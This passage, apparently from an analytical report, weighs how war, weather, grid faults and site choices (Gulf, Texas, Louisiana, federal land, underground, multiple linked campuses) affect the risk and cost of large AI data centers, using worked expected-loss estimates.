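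That division of ownership affects how each side sees the risk, because if a strike destroyed the campus, G42 would lose most of the capital and OpenAI would lose computing capacity and time. In *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues quote Winston Ma, an AI investor and New York University professor, who warns that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf could end up with "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

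#### The case for continuing

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case for building in the Gulf. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), he argues that the war has not removed the region's three advantages: government investment funds that can wait decades for a return, cheap energy, and a location near users in South Asia, East Africa and the eastern Mediterranean.

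Closeness to users matters least for a training campus. Soliman puts the round-trip delay to South Asian users at 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 from the eastern United States. The shorter delay could improve a chatbot, but it doesn't help a training run because no users are waiting for replies.

Cheap energy helps training as well. Industrial electricity in the UAE and Saudi Arabia costs 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the US rate, according to Latitude Media. A campus with 1,000 MW of IT power and a total demand of 1,300 MW would therefore save roughly

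1.3 million kW × 8,760 hours × $0.055 ≈ $630 million a year

That saving would offset about a 1.6% yearly chance of losing a $40 billion campus entirely. The invented figures used earlier for a war-prone region, a 10% yearly chance of war and a 30% chance that a war destroys the campus, give a 3% yearly chance of loss, so cheap electricity would offset only about half of the war risk. A lasting peace could lower the risk enough to reverse this result, while a wider attack on the region's power stations could eliminate the saving. The Next Web reports that the war has already made cheap power less certain for large users, even in energy-rich states.

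Soliman's argument about capital is stronger as a prediction that building will continue than as a defence of the investment. State funds can afford to keep building after an attack, and they have. Brookfield, a large investment company, is also going ahead with a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. But their willingness to continue doesn't make a strike less likely. Soliman points to Taiwan, which built the world's leading chip industry under decades of threats from China. Unlike Amazon's Gulf data centers, though, Taiwan's factories have not been attacked.

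The performance of air defences gives some support for continuing to build. Soliman cites figures to 6 May in which about 93% of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 95% of its 5,208 drones failed to hit anything, and concludes that defending AI data centers is feasible. But 403 missiles and drones got through. Defences that greatly reduce the damage to a country can still fail to protect a campus that the enemy especially wants to hit.

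Companies investing in the Gulf have reached different conclusions about the risk. A consultant to data center operators there told Fattah and her colleagues that local investors were undeterred, while foreign ones were split between carrying on and waiting. Amazon plans to provide up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028, which suggests continued interest in the region but is a much smaller commitment than a gigawatt in one place.

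### What Texas and Louisiana offer

American developers have also built in places they knew had serious hazards. Work began at Abilene, Texas, three years after the state's 2021 grid emergency, and Meta chose Louisiana after Hurricanes Laura and Ida. But both states offered substantial tax breaks and room to build quickly.

At Abilene, Texas, the developer found space for eight large buildings and its own gas plant. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is to supply Meta's campus from seven new gas-fired power plants, according to Latitude Media. Both states also exempt qualifying data centers from state sales tax. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, servers and networking cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, so the exemption saves around $1.6 billion per gigawatt in Texas, where the tax rate is 6.25%, and $1.3 billion in Louisiana, where it is 5%.

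A hurricane that stopped a 1,000 MW campus for a week once every ten years would cost an average of about $20 million a year in AI cloud revenue. Louisiana's tax exemption would cover that for more than sixty years. A winter storm that stopped a Texas campus for two days once a decade would cost less. These figures leave out repairs, and the exemption is less of an advantage if another state offers the same one. Even so, accepting the weather risk looks reasonable for a site that trains models. If the campus later earned $100 billion a year selling access to models, the same week-long outage would cost an average of $190 million a year, and the exemption would cover that for only about seven years.

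How developers act after a failure is some of the best evidence of their priorities. Weather shut down part of the Abilene campus in January 2026. In March, when Oracle and OpenAI dropped their plans to expand there, Meta was considering taking over the expansion site, according to Bloomberg. Meta evidently did not think the outage had made the location unusable.

Accepting the risk of a storm differs from accepting the risk of war because a storm usually interrupts a campus without destroying the chips. Engineers can also fix the weaknesses a storm exposes before the next one, but after a failed attack, the enemy can learn from it too.

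### Federal and military land

The US government has offered developers some of its own land. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find sites that private companies could lease for large AI data centers. President Trump replaced that order in July with one that also told agencies to make land available. The Energy Department selected four sites the same month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force invited proposals for roughly 3,000 acres (12 square kilometres) at five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee.

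The main attraction was speed, because some of the sites already had power lines and other heavy infrastructure, and the government hoped to shorten the permit process. Developers who are offered land still have to sign a lease, secure electricity and pay for the campus. None of the five largest campuses in Epoch AI's data is on land from these offers.

Building on federal land can help protect a campus against intruders. A developer inside a military base could benefit from the base's outer fence, armed guards and checks on everyone who enters. The Defense and Energy departments also have legal powers to stop drones, which private companies lack. But a lease doesn't by itself commit the armed forces to defend the tenant, and a base's guards may have other priorities in an emergency. The protection also doesn't cover the many kilometres of power lines and gas pipelines beyond the boundary.

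In a war, putting a campus on a military base might increase its risk of being hit, because an enemy may already want to attack the base and a missile aimed at the runway could hit the campus instead. The Abu Dhabi campus is near an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has targeted during the war. Putting a civilian campus among military buildings also works against the legal duty to keep civilians away from military objectives where feasible. Federal land is therefore more useful for protecting a campus against burglars, saboteurs and small drones than against a state. Whether it reduces exposure to weather depends entirely on where the land is.

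### Remote and underground sites

A remote campus puts fewer bystanders at risk from an explosion, a fire or the exhaust of a gas plant, and it may face less local opposition. But the power grid is usually sparser far from cities. Suppose a transmission line has one serious fault a year for every 200 kilometres. A campus 20 kilometres from a strong substation would lose its line once in ten years, and one 200 kilometres away would lose it every year. Repair crews and replacement parts also have further to travel. A second line along a different route would help, but a long one costs more and takes longer to build.

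Building a campus in a remote area protects bystanders more reliably than it protects the campus. A site that draws a gigawatt of power is still easy to find, and a state may be more willing to strike a target with few civilians nearby.

Hardened buildings can protect the campus itself. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, told Fattah and her colleagues that walls and protection for servers add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center. That would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion for the $30 billion first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, or roughly $75 million to $105 million a year if the protection lasts twenty years. At the hypothetical 3% yearly risk of destruction, the expected war loss is $900 million a year, so the protection would pay for itself if it prevented about an eighth of that loss. However, the cost estimate comes from a seller, and panels that stop fragments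 may not stop a missile.

Building underground can protect the chips much better, but it takes longer and makes cooling harder. Operators have put data centers in old mines, bunkers and caves. A 1,000 MW campus would still have to release more than 1,000 MW of heat outdoors and bring in at least as much electricity, so some equipment has to stay on the surface. An attack could still stop the campus, but the operator would have a much better chance of keeping its most expensive equipment, and the outage might last weeks instead of a year.

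Delay is likely to be the largest cost of building underground. If construction takes an extra year, and a third of the $10 billion in revenue lost that year would have been profit, the delay costs $3.3 billion. A shelter that prevented all damage would take almost three years to recover that amount, before any construction costs, at a $40 billion campus in the war-prone region, where the expected loss is $1.2 billion a year. At an American campus with an expected war loss of $20 million a year, it would take 165 years. The UAE's reported idea of using mountains only for the most sensitive data makes more sense than burying the whole project, because sensitive data needs far less space and power than a training run.

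Dubai is also considering building part of its new airport underground (Warner, 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*). The two projects may compete for the same specialist builders.

### One site or four

Spreading a project over several sites limits what a single event can destroy without changing the average loss, as in the earlier comparison of one campus with ten. How much it helps depends on whether one event can reach all the sites. Compare one campus of 1,000 MW with four of 250 MW, and suppose each campus has a 4% chance per year of a long outage. Both arrangements lose an average of 40 MW of capacity a year. If the four sites fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is

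0.04⁴ ≈ 0.0000026

or about once in 390,000 years, compared with once in 25 years for the single campus.

Now suppose a quarter of each site's risk comes from one event, such as a war or the collapse of a shared grid, that has a 1% chance per year and stops all four sites. Each site's total risk is still 4%.

| | One site | Four independent sites | Four sites with a shared 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
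| Average capacity lost (MW) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Yearly chance of losing some capacity | 4% | 15% | 12% |
| Yearly chance of losing everything | 4% | 0.0003% | 1% |

The shared event makes losing all four sites almost 4,000 times as likely as it would be if their risks were independent. A total loss is still less likely with four sites than with one, but only by a factor of four. Adding more sites barely helps unless some are out of the event's reach.

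The UAE's proposed network falls between the two cases. A war with Iran could threaten every site in the country, but it wouldn't necessarily destroy them all. With the same 10% chance of war and 30% chance of destruction, a single campus faces a 3% yearly chance of total loss. Four sites whose fates in the war are independent face

0.1 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.0008

or about once in 1,200 years. Spreading out within one country can therefore reduce the chance of losing everything even when all the sites face the same enemy.

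The benefit shrinks if the country has to divide its air defences. Suppose weaker protection raises each of the four sites' chance of destruction in a war to 60%. The chance of losing all four is then 1.3% a year, still less than half the single campus's risk. But the average annual loss doubles, from 3% of the project's capacity to 6%. Four sites also need four sets of guards and spare parts, and more trained repair staff. Soliman recommends spreading out gigawatt-scale capacity and also considers giving data center clusters their own air defences. A government with a limited supply of interceptors may have to choose between the two.

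#### Training across linked sites

Using separate sites protects a training run only if the developer can still use the undamaged sites for it. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated network would connect its Atlanta campus with one in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 kilometres away, so that both could work on the same training job. The two campuses are far enough apart that a tornado or a local grid failure is very unlikely to stop both.

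If two linked campuses each have a 2% chance per year of a long outage, a training run that needs both has about a 4% chance per year of being interrupted. The chance that both have a long outage in the same year is 0.04% if they fail independently. Linking the sites makes interruptions more likely but a complete stop much less likely. When one site fails, the other can load the latest checkpoint and continue at perhaps half speed, provided it can hold the whole model. The developer doesn't have to find a second site or adapt the software during the emergency.

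The link between sites slows training and adds another way for the joint run to fail. Light takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back, which matters little if each training step lasts several seconds. The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with a trillion parameters, a gradient stored at two bytes per number takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it one way would take 1.6 seconds at 10 terabits a second, or 16 seconds at 1 terabit a second. Engineers can send some of the data while the chips are still computing, or have the sites exchange results less often, though less frequent exchanges can make training less effective.

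A cut cable would interrupt the joint run without damaging either campus. If both sites have a recent checkpoint, either can continue alone until crews repair the cable.
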